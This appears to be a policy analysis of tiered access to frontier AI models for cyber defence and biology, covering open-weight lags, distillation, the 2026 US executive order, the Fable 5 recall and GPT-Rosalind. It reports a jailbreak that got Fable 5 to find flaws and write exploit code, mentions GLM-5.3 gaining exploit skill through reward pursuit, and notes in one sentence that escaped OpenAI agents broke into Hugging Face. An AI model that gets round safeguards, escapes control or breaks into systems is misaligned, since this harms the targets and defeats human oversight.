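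The post that Mediafax reproduced also describes a new paper on the 13 large firms that got Mythos Preview first. The paper estimates that their flaw disclosures rose by about 120% relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't serve. That is roughly 36 extra flaws per firm a month on a base of 29. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the gain was only about 40%. Those 26 firms could buy other advanced models, so the smaller figure is probably nearer to what Mythos Preview added. Even that figure is uncertain, because Anthropic chose the 13 firms and they had the credits to spend.

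Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This helps defenders, because the backlog of unchecked reports was one of the worst delays in Anthropic's open-source work. It also means that the head start mostly delayed attackers' exploits, since someone with a cheaper model could perhaps have found many of the same flaws in April but would have struggled to turn them into attacks.

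### Distillation

A developer that wants to copy a stronger model can send it many requests and train its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to get the same behaviour from scratch, and it requires only an account.

Similar scores alone can't prove that one model was copied from another, because companies that train on similar tasks may end up with similar models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than eight weeks before GLM-5.2 appeared, so any copying from it must have been quick.

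The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. If the public version of a model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few to learn from, so a copy could pick up the model's general programming skill without that ability. Refusals would then turn away criminals and also leave a gap in the training data of anyone who copies the model.

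The controls on trusted-access programmes also make distillation harder. A copier would need thousands of answers from the least restricted tier, but the companies check who joins, and Anthropic keeps records of what its members ask. Products such as Claude Security return only findings, which gives a copier even less to train on. These measures are weaker against someone who distils the public model's general abilities. If attack skills follow from general progress in programming, as AISI believes, a copier could gain much of the same capability from answers that contain no hacking.

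GLM-5.3 may show another limit of blocking distillation. Z.ai says it improved the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, rewarding it for success on simulated tasks, including security ones. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company meant to make the model better at finding flaws, and the jump in exploit writing was an unintended result of the model pursuing rewards. If this is right, blocking every distiller would not have prevented the largest open-weight advance of the summer. Z.ai has an obvious reason to prefer this account to Graphistry's, but both could be true because Graphistry's claim concerned the earlier model.

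### From test scores to usable attacks

Some differences between benchmarks and real attacks give defenders longer than the lag in scores suggests. AISI's simulated networks have nobody watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to get. Most ExploitBench tasks tell the model what the flaw is. A criminal group also has to choose a target, run the software that lets a model operate a computer for hours, and get away with the money or data. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the network attack because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, better surrounding software could fix that without a new model.

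Lower costs help attackers because many cheap attempts can make up for a model's unreliability. AISI estimated that one long run at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In the Vals test, a run cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as three attempts with a model that succeeds three times in ten. In a defended network, the extra attempts would also create more activity for defenders to detect.

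Letting a model process more text per attempt also helps. Lyptus Research found that a fivefold increase let GPT-5.3-Codex handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours, up from 3.1. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, has removed the remaining barriers, because anyone with modest savings can run it day and night with almost no human help. The tests don't fully support this claim, since none of them pitted a model against a well-defended network. It is more plausible for the neglected servers of a small hospital.

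Attackers can also pick tasks that suit a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 29 October report in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. Because the fix reveals the flaw, the lag behind closed models hardly matters for this kind of attack.

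Real incidents are starting to appear, although they are hard to attribute. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a "Black October", when a wave of critical flaws became public and cyber risks from AI began to materialise. Disclosures don't reveal which models people used to find the flaws, so it is unclear whether open or closed weights were responsible. The lack of safeguards has helped defenders too. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the leading American models refused to help investigate, so its staff used GLM-5.2 instead.

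### The lags that scenarios assume

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. The real gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 was between two weeks and about four months, near or below the bottom of that range. For open weights, the scenario "Decentralised mayhem" assumed that a company would publish a matching model after four months, the short end of what AISI measured. Transformation Economy assumes an 18-month lag, more than double the 7 months at the top of AISI's current range. Even the 2025 gap was no more than 10 months. A scenario that gives defenders 18 months before open-weight models catch up needs some reason for the lag to grow.

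One such reason is that an unusually large jump, like Mythos Preview's, leaves the others with further to go. The 11 to 14 months estimated above includes the 12.6-month average wait that Commey assumed for well-resourced attackers, but that agreement is partly luck, because Commey's attackers can also steal a model or build their own. A year is also the optimistic case. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in two months, and another step of that size would end the head start on exploit writing well before the spring of 2027.

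Training directly on hacking tasks shortens the lag, as do better tools for running models as agents. A chip shortage would lengthen it if it kept open-weight developers from training larger models. The decision to publish affects the lag most directly. American officials seem to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios, but the White House's voluntary review for cyber risk leaves them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Developers could also help by waiting a little longer to release weights. If Z.ai had held its weights back for three months instead of two weeks, its partners could have fixed 24% of their systems at the worked example's pace before anyone could download the model.

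## Who controls the list of trusted users?

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own trusted users. By the end of that month, US officials were approving customers for both companies' newest models. In December the government still influenced who got early access, but it is hard to tell how much. Officials call the process voluntary, and they finished its rules in August without publishing them.

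### The order of 2 June

American officials had tested unreleased models for some time. CAISI made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported. Developers often handed over versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could see what the model itself could do. Under these agreements, the companies still decided who could use their models.

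President Trump went further on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, in three steps:

1. A developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, decides this with a classified test of cyber abilities.
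2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

Under the third step, a participating company no longer controls its own list of trusted users. The second step is also stricter than many news reports suggested. In the text, the 30-day review comes before even vetted defenders get the model, not just before public release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview before the preview".

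In the worked example, that month's wait reduces the share of systems defenders fix from 78% to 75% if attackers are a year behind, and from 34% to 24% if attackers are only four months behind. The government could avoid this loss by telling the chosen defenders in advance, because they need a month to organise anyway. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want a month of exclusive access to a flaw-finding model. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the model, but does not specify them.

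The order rules out mandatory licensing and leaves developers free not to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if a major developer declines, officials set the threshold too narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

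One clause of the order promotes wider access by directing the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order relies on existing budgets. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the agency that would do much of this work.

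### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter invoking export controls, the rules on what Americans may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

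The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, a major backer of the company, had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic tested eight other models, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and the letter to Anthropic did not apply to it.

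On this account, the recall did nothing to keep the demonstrated ability from attackers. Anthropic itself made the comparison with other models, but some outsiders shared its doubts about the order. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

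On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. So the more dangerous model came back first, for vetted Americans, while the public version with stronger safeguards remained unavailable. That order makes sense under tiered access, but Anthropic had also vetted the foreign partners in Glasswing, and on 30 June it was still negotiating their access with the government.

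The recall probably did limited harm to defenders. It covered only the two new models, so Glasswing partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. The effects on Anthropic outlasted the order. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding more often. It also promised officials earlier access to major models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and a large allocation of computing power for government tests.

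Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a technique by how much it adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since eight other models could do the same. If officials had agreed to such a scale in May, they would have had a reason to wait before recalling the model.

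### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and, at the government's request, gave it to a small group of partners first. AsiaOne reported that the group had about 20 members and that only customers the administration had approved could join. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, which is different from asking permission. The two accounts leave it unclear whether OpenAI could have included a customer whom officials opposed.

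OpenAI objected to the process while complying with it. The Decoder quoted the company as saying that government access of this kind should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that the company accepted a short restriction as the best route to a broad release within weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of its general models by August, so that judgment seems to have been right.

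### A list that outsiders cannot read

In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models (reproduced in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same week, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme that works with private companies to find and fix flaws. This was probably the clearinghouse that the June order had called for by 2 July. One source told CNBC that it would make the White House a hub for deciding which organisations could test or use the newest models (reported in Income Magazine, *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*).

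A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, saying that testing was voluntary and companies decided when and how widely to release. Both accounts could be true if officials leave the public release to the company but decide who gets the model in the weeks before it. The June order already provided for choosing those early partners jointly. Nobody has made clear whether a company can overrule the government about a name on the list, and the June recall gave companies a reason not to try.

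The White House completed its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It later showed the framework to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The non-profit group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text and the legal authority behind it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

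The partner list was no clearer. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were confused about the "trusted partner" programme, and suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. A utility that wanted to join would not have known what it had to prove or to whom.

Foreign governments were in a similar position. That month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the report, adds that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a group of US organisations. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but this may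 have happened before the request, so it doesn't show that OpenAI refused.

From late September the administration emphasised how companies supervise their models. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and outside reviews, which the law firm sees as a move towards lighter regulation. The accord leaves open who may use the models. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines for auditors and board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

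The June order remained in force alongside the accord. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described testing under the order as voluntary and run by the NSA. Anthropic and the government were also jointly reviewing applicants to the company's least restricted tier. More rules may follow, because Trump gave a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, wants the government to be the "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). He has discussed making companies report incidents, which is separate from choosing their customers.

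### What a government can do that a company cannot

Unlike a company, a government can set binding rules for every developer in its territory, including orders to wait. Officials can also check applicants against intelligence records, which might reveal that an applicant who meets Anthropic's requirements is a front company for a foreign agency. A government can also prosecute misuse, which the June order made a priority, and pay for repairs that a utility could not afford.

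A company can see what its users do and respond within minutes, one account at a time, whereas the Commerce Department's letter in June covered all foreign nationals. A company can also sell to vetted defenders in other countries without a diplomatic agreement and refuse uses that its own government wants.

Neither the government nor the company can stop someone from downloading a capable model that a foreign developer has published. The government depends on the company for most facts about how people use a model, and the company depends on the government for permission to operate. A sensible division would be for officials to write the rules, apply them to all developers and check for foreign agents, while companies run the accounts. Anthropic's joint review has a similar form, but the government's part has no public criteria.

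Since the recall, AI developers have had to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A developer that checked could obey a similar order in the future without disconnecting Americans, which would make such an order politically easier to issue.

### Access as reward or punishment

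US Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained in June that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." If officials can choose users in private, they can favour friends and exclude critics. The Stimson Center similarly worries that officials could use safety reviews to discipline a developer that had defied them.

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho for the Congressional Research Service, describes a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic wanted to exclude the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors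 not to do business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a California judge temporarily blocked the measures. In August, the judge permanently struck down one designation and the instruction to contractors, ruling that the department had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation under a different law. By the autumn, one part of the government was helping Anthropic vet users while another was free to remove its products from military systems.

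This history makes it plausible that the June recall was partly a punishment. The government left GPT-5.5 alone, although that model could do what the Amazon researchers had shown, and OpenAI's military contracts also exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. But there is good evidence for a simpler explanation, which is that nervous officials misjudged a technical report. The warning came from Amazon, which had no obvious interest in hurting a company it had invested in. Officials restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, although OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also spent the spring telling Washington how dangerous Mythos was, and David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said this had alarmed everyone.

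Outsiders cannot settle this because the letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic accepted in its statement that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Written reasons would make an honest decision easier to defend and a reprisal easier to challenge.

A developer can go to court, as Anthropic did against the Defense Department. It won temporary relief within a month, but the final ruling took almost six months. An applicant whom officials leave off the partner list has much less recourse, because the June order creates no enforceable rights. Executive orders routinely include this disclaimer, and it doesn't block claims under other laws, but a rejected water company would struggle to challenge a secret standard in court. Officials could reply that appeals would use up the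 time that early access is meant to save. Letting decisions take effect immediately and hearing appeals afterwards would address that concern, so it doesn't justify having no appeal.

### Too much power in too few hands

John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the June measures a "power grab", and Combs reports that at least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to officials with their own concerns. In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued that whoever sees the models first can also deny them to the public.

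The signatories worry about companies as well as officials. If only the largest developers know the rules, they can prepare for and influence them, while a small laboratory learns them after it has built its model. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) makes the same point. RUSI adds that a government can more easily pressure a developer that negotiates alone, without a shared standard to point to.

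A fair defense of tiered access is that somebody has to choose the users. Private companies made the choice before June, and voters cannot remove their executives. The Stimson Center, which wants resilience to replace restriction, concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. The NSA also has a reason to keep its test secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold. But secrecy about the test doesn't require secrecy about who is eligible for the partner list, how to apply or how long a restriction lasts. The September letter asked for disclosure except where national security requires secrecy.

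### Leaving out other countries

Defenders outside the United States can lose access because of a decision they have no part in. RUSI argues that the recall proved this to allies and gives them reasons to build their own models. It points to a European Commission package on technological independence and a British plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, involving BAE Systems and other defence firms. Countries that can't afford to build a frontier model can adapt Chinese open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen.

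The State Department told Combs's newspaper that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies. An official told Politico that Washington wanted to test models and secure American systems before sharing the models. Governments ordinarily aim to secure their own countries first, and a short delay for allies may do little harm.

However, nationality is a poor guide to which defenders matter to Americans. Siemens and Schneider Electric, for example, are European, but American power stations and waterworks use their equipment. An order that cuts off foreign engineers slows repairs to the systems it is supposed to protect. The June letter even covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom presumably build the company's safeguards.

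### Criteria that applicants could read

A paper from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, proposes a public standard called Responsible Advanced Access. Its four contributors work for Comcast, the American cable company, which could benefit from rules that favour operators of communications networks. The standard is modelled on how researchers report software flaws. Before the late 1980s, reporting had no consistent rules, so some researchers published flaws at once and some vendors denied them. Shared procedures led to the current practice of giving vendors a period of private notice before publication, and gave researchers some protection from accusations.

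They argue that no developer knows enough about every industry's equipment to pick the right defenders, and that an unexplained choice gives some firms an advantage over competitors. They had companies' private decisions in mind, but both arguments also apply to a White House list. The paper poses five questions that any access programme should answer in public. The table applies them to the government's process and to the companies' programmes as they stood in November.

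| Question | White House process | Anthropic and OpenAI programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | The order names infrastructure operators as intended users, but no selection criteria are public | Published requirements for most tiers |
| What must participants do? | Not public | Published rules on security, data retention and permitted work |
| In what order do groups get access? | Government first, for up to 30 days, then partners, with no stated limit on the partner stage | By tier, changing with each model |
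| Who coordinates? | The Treasury, the NSA and other agencies | Each company separately, with government review for Anthropic's top tier |
| What happens to those who break the rules? | Not public | The company can narrow or end access |

The companies do better on this test, although they wrote their own rules and can change them. The five questions also omit RUSI's question about what recourse people have if they are denied access. An independent reviewer who could overturn rejections would provide that recourse, whether a company or the government made the decision.

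RUSI cites the EU as evidence that a government can act openly. The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. This is a useful precedent for testing models, but it doesn't settle how to allocate access to a scarce one, because the powers RUSI describes do not include choosing a company's customers.

### Which way the pressures pushed

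| Pressure | Effect in 2026 | Did the scenarios foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials wanting to see models first | Towards lockdown, by up to 30 days per model | Yes: in Take-Off the US government gets each model months before anyone else |
| Alarm over a jailbreak | Strongly towards lockdown, for 18 days | No: governments in the scenarios delay releases or take over companies, but do not recall a product on sale |
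| The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic | Fewer federal users of Anthropic's models | No: in *AI 2027* the leading company and the government grow closer |
| Developers wanting customers | Towards wider release | Yes: competition drives releases in *AI 2027* |
| Allies wanting access | Slightly towards wider release, with delays | Yes: allies get late or limited access in *AI 2027* and Take-Off |
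| Groups wanting published rules | No change by September | Partly: "Licensed utopia" has public thresholds, but a treaty creates them |

Money explains much of the push towards wider release. By May, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to Harris and Cho, while its Defense Department contract was worth at most $200 million. Losing ordinary customers would hurt it far more than losing the Pentagon. RUSI notes that companies also have an opposing incentive, since earning officials' trust may win them government business and an advantage over rivals. This may be why OpenAI followed the customer list despite objecting to it.

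Banks, utilities and foreign governments had been worried since Mythos appeared, and many wanted help defending themselves, but they had little leverage over Washington. European leaders met Amodei and other AI executives around the G7 summit in June, but RUSI found no conclusive result on access. They had more success with the companies, which could offer partnerships directly. By July OpenAI had cyber-defence arrangements with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency. AISI kept early access to some models. It fared better than its counterpart in *AI 2027*, and the obstacle it faced was the American government rather than a developer.

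Competition with China was an argument both for and against restricting access. In *AI 2027* and Take-Off, officials keep the best models secret for fear that China will steal them and catch up. Some of Trump's advisers drew the opposite conclusion. When Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 in July, Sacks called it worrying and warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed its own innovation. China's leading laboratories were also publishing their strongest models, which the scenarios mostly assumed China would keep to itself. Each American restriction therefore gave foreign banks and hospitals another reason to download a Chinese model.

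## Does tiered access work for biology?

OpenAI and Anthropic also use tiers to control who gets help with biology. Vetted scientists get abilities that the public doesn't, and the companies hope some will use them to prevent and treat disease. But a few months of early access help a vaccine developer much less than a browser maker. In biology the tiers mainly keep dangerous help away from the public, so their success depends even more on nobody publishing an equivalent model.

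### How biology differs from software

Mozilla can send a patch for a Firefox flaw to millions of computers within days at almost no cost. A vaccine has to go through laboratory work, trials, approval and manufacture, and then be given to each person. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from discovering a drug's target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. The work goes faster in emergencies. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain and the United States authorised their first vaccines that December, though many poorer countries waited another year or more for enough doses.

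A model mostly speeds up early research. If designing a vaccine takes 2 months and everything afterwards takes 10 (invented numbers), a model that halves the design time brings the vaccine forward from month 12 to month 11. OpenAI argues that early gains compound, because better candidates and better experiments save work later. That is plausible for ordinary drugs, but the benefit arrives years after early access begins.

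Mozilla can also ask a model to search all of Firefox for bugs, but nobody can list every pathogen that might one day infect people. A vaccine developer therefore has to guess which threat to prepare for or wait until one appears.

Other differences make restriction more attractive in biology. Every organisation with a computer has software to defend, but few laboratories need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a developer can refuse that help to most of the public without doing much harm. One failure may also do far more damage. Unlike a break-in at a hospital, a contagious disease spreads by itself, and one successful attack could outweigh hundreds of failed ones. It is far easier to imagine a pathogen causing the devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis than stolen passwords doing so.

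Biology slows attackers down too. A ransomware gang can use an exploit minutes after getting it, while someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Acquiring these takes time, during which suppliers, police or the AI developer may notice something.

### Which defences fit inside a head start?

In the head-start formula, defenders achieve nothing unless the head start, *H*, is longer than the delay, *d*, before their first results. The worked example assumed a one-month delay for software defenders. For a new vaccine, the delay includes research, trials and setting up production, and it lasted about 11 months even for COVID-19. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests in 2026. If the lag in biology is similar, the head start will end before a vaccine project begun on its first day has protected anyone.

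Some other defences are quicker. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She says she is no expert in biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. The table breaks them down further, with rough judgements about timing.

| Defence | What takes the time | Realistic within a few months? |
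|---|---|---|
| Better software for companies that already screen DNA orders | Building and testing it | Yes |
| Making every DNA supplier screen its orders | Legislation and agreement between countries | Unlikely |
| Better analysis of existing disease data | Building and testing software | Mostly |
| New disease-monitoring sites | Money, equipment and trained staff | A few sites |
| Stockpiles of masks and other equipment | Money and factory capacity | Partly |
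| A vaccine against a threat nobody has worked on | Research, trials and manufacture | No |
| A universal flu vaccine or broad antiviral drugs | Many years of research and trials | No |

The defences that fit within the buffer are mostly software, and early access to a model could help developers build them. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company with sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, checks what an ordered piece of DNA would do, so it may catch a dangerous design that doesn't resemble anything on existing lists. Stockpiling masks doesn't require a model, so governments can start buying them as soon as they believe a dangerous capability is coming. Better forecasting, Toner's other way of lengthening the buffer, therefore matters more in biology than a longer period of secrecy.

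Defenders can also prepare to respond faster after an outbreak starts. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time needed for a new vaccine to 100 days and has GPT-Rosalind to help. A disease can spread widely in that time, so the plan still depends on masks, testing and monitoring to slow it.

Toner thinks the newest model can be used to defend against older ones in some cases, but this is harder in biology. Her example is a vaccine designed with a newer model against a virus designed with an older one. This works badly if models improve faster than factories can respond. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on 3 June 2026 and its successor on 30 October. A vaccine designed with the first would probably still have been in early testing when the second came out.

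Open-weight models may already have caught up at one level of biological ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says that the company first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as having "High" biological capability, the second-highest level in its safety framework, in July 2025. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched ChatGPT agent by about February 2026. The lag may be longer in biology, but governments shouldn't count on that.

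### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, on 16 April 2026. At first only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users on secure systems. Everyone else got a free add-on that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

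OpenAI has since widened access several times. On 29 May it began sponsoring outside developers who build tools against pandemics and offered the model to selected American and allied government bodies (Buntz 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). On 11 September it opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. In October it added sponsored access for academic laboratories, but only at universities in the United States (OpenAI, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*).

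Much of this is tiered access but not differential access. A drug company that uses the model to find a cancer treatment is doing valuable work, but it isn't preparing for an attack. Rosalind Biodefense is the part aimed at defenders, and its partners mostly described plans at the launch. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how the tools could help choose better candidate treatments, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add the model to its protein-engineering platform. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a five-part plan, and trusted access is only the first part.

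The programme now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, and an organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, presumably because it has checked them less.

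The controls for biology differ from those for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model not to refuse advanced biology questions, although it still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI relied mainly on vetting customers and on monitoring that could lead it to restrict or end their access. It did not use automatic filters to block answers as they appeared. Checking afterwards makes more sense for biology than for exploits, because an attacker would still have months of laboratory work to do, but OpenAI can't take back an answer the user has already copied.

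GPT-Rosalind-6, the October model, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model. OpenAI gave it no further training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The two models differ in which questions they answer and who may ask them. Rosalind's customers must also have a qualified person review its output before relying on it for experiments or publications.

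On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the restricted model, GPT-Rosalind-6, refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly. The public model, Astra, refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. The 15-point difference in correct answers is smaller than the 20-point difference in refusals, so the refusals could explain all of it. If they do, the public model already has the restricted model's knowledge, and someone who got around Astra's safeguards could probably learn about as much as an approved laboratory. OpenAI had, by contrast, given GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra biological training that the public model lacked.

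The new version also refuses more questions than the old one, which refused only 1.8%. OpenAI lets Research customers keep using 5.5, so a laboratory can choose between the more capable model and the one that refuses less often.

OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High for biology, below Critical. It gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubts that those two should be rated Critical but isn't confident.

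### Anthropic's thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns models that could help people make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns models that could help them make novel ones.

Defenders can prepare for a known threat by stocking an existing vaccine, preparing tests and checking DNA orders against a list. Against a novel threat, they have only general defences, such as masks, disease monitoring and the ability to develop vaccines quickly. A model that explains a known weapon matters most to people without much training, whom identity checks can mostly exclude. Making a novel weapon would probably take a skilled team, which can look like any other laboratory when it applies for access.

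The company introduced its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. When the classifiers on Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, flag a biological question, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. The user still gets some help, which is often better than a refusal.

The classifiers initially flagged a lot of harmless work. In August Anthropic rewrote their flagging rules and retrained them, which IntuitionLabs reports reduced the number of biological questions going to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. But The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* notes that work on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development.

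Anthropic gives professionals access through vetting, as it does for penetration testers. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a programme, developed with the US government, that gives scientists access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5.1. Enrolment had not yet opened in September. By the time of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Do chatbots help novices in a laboratory?

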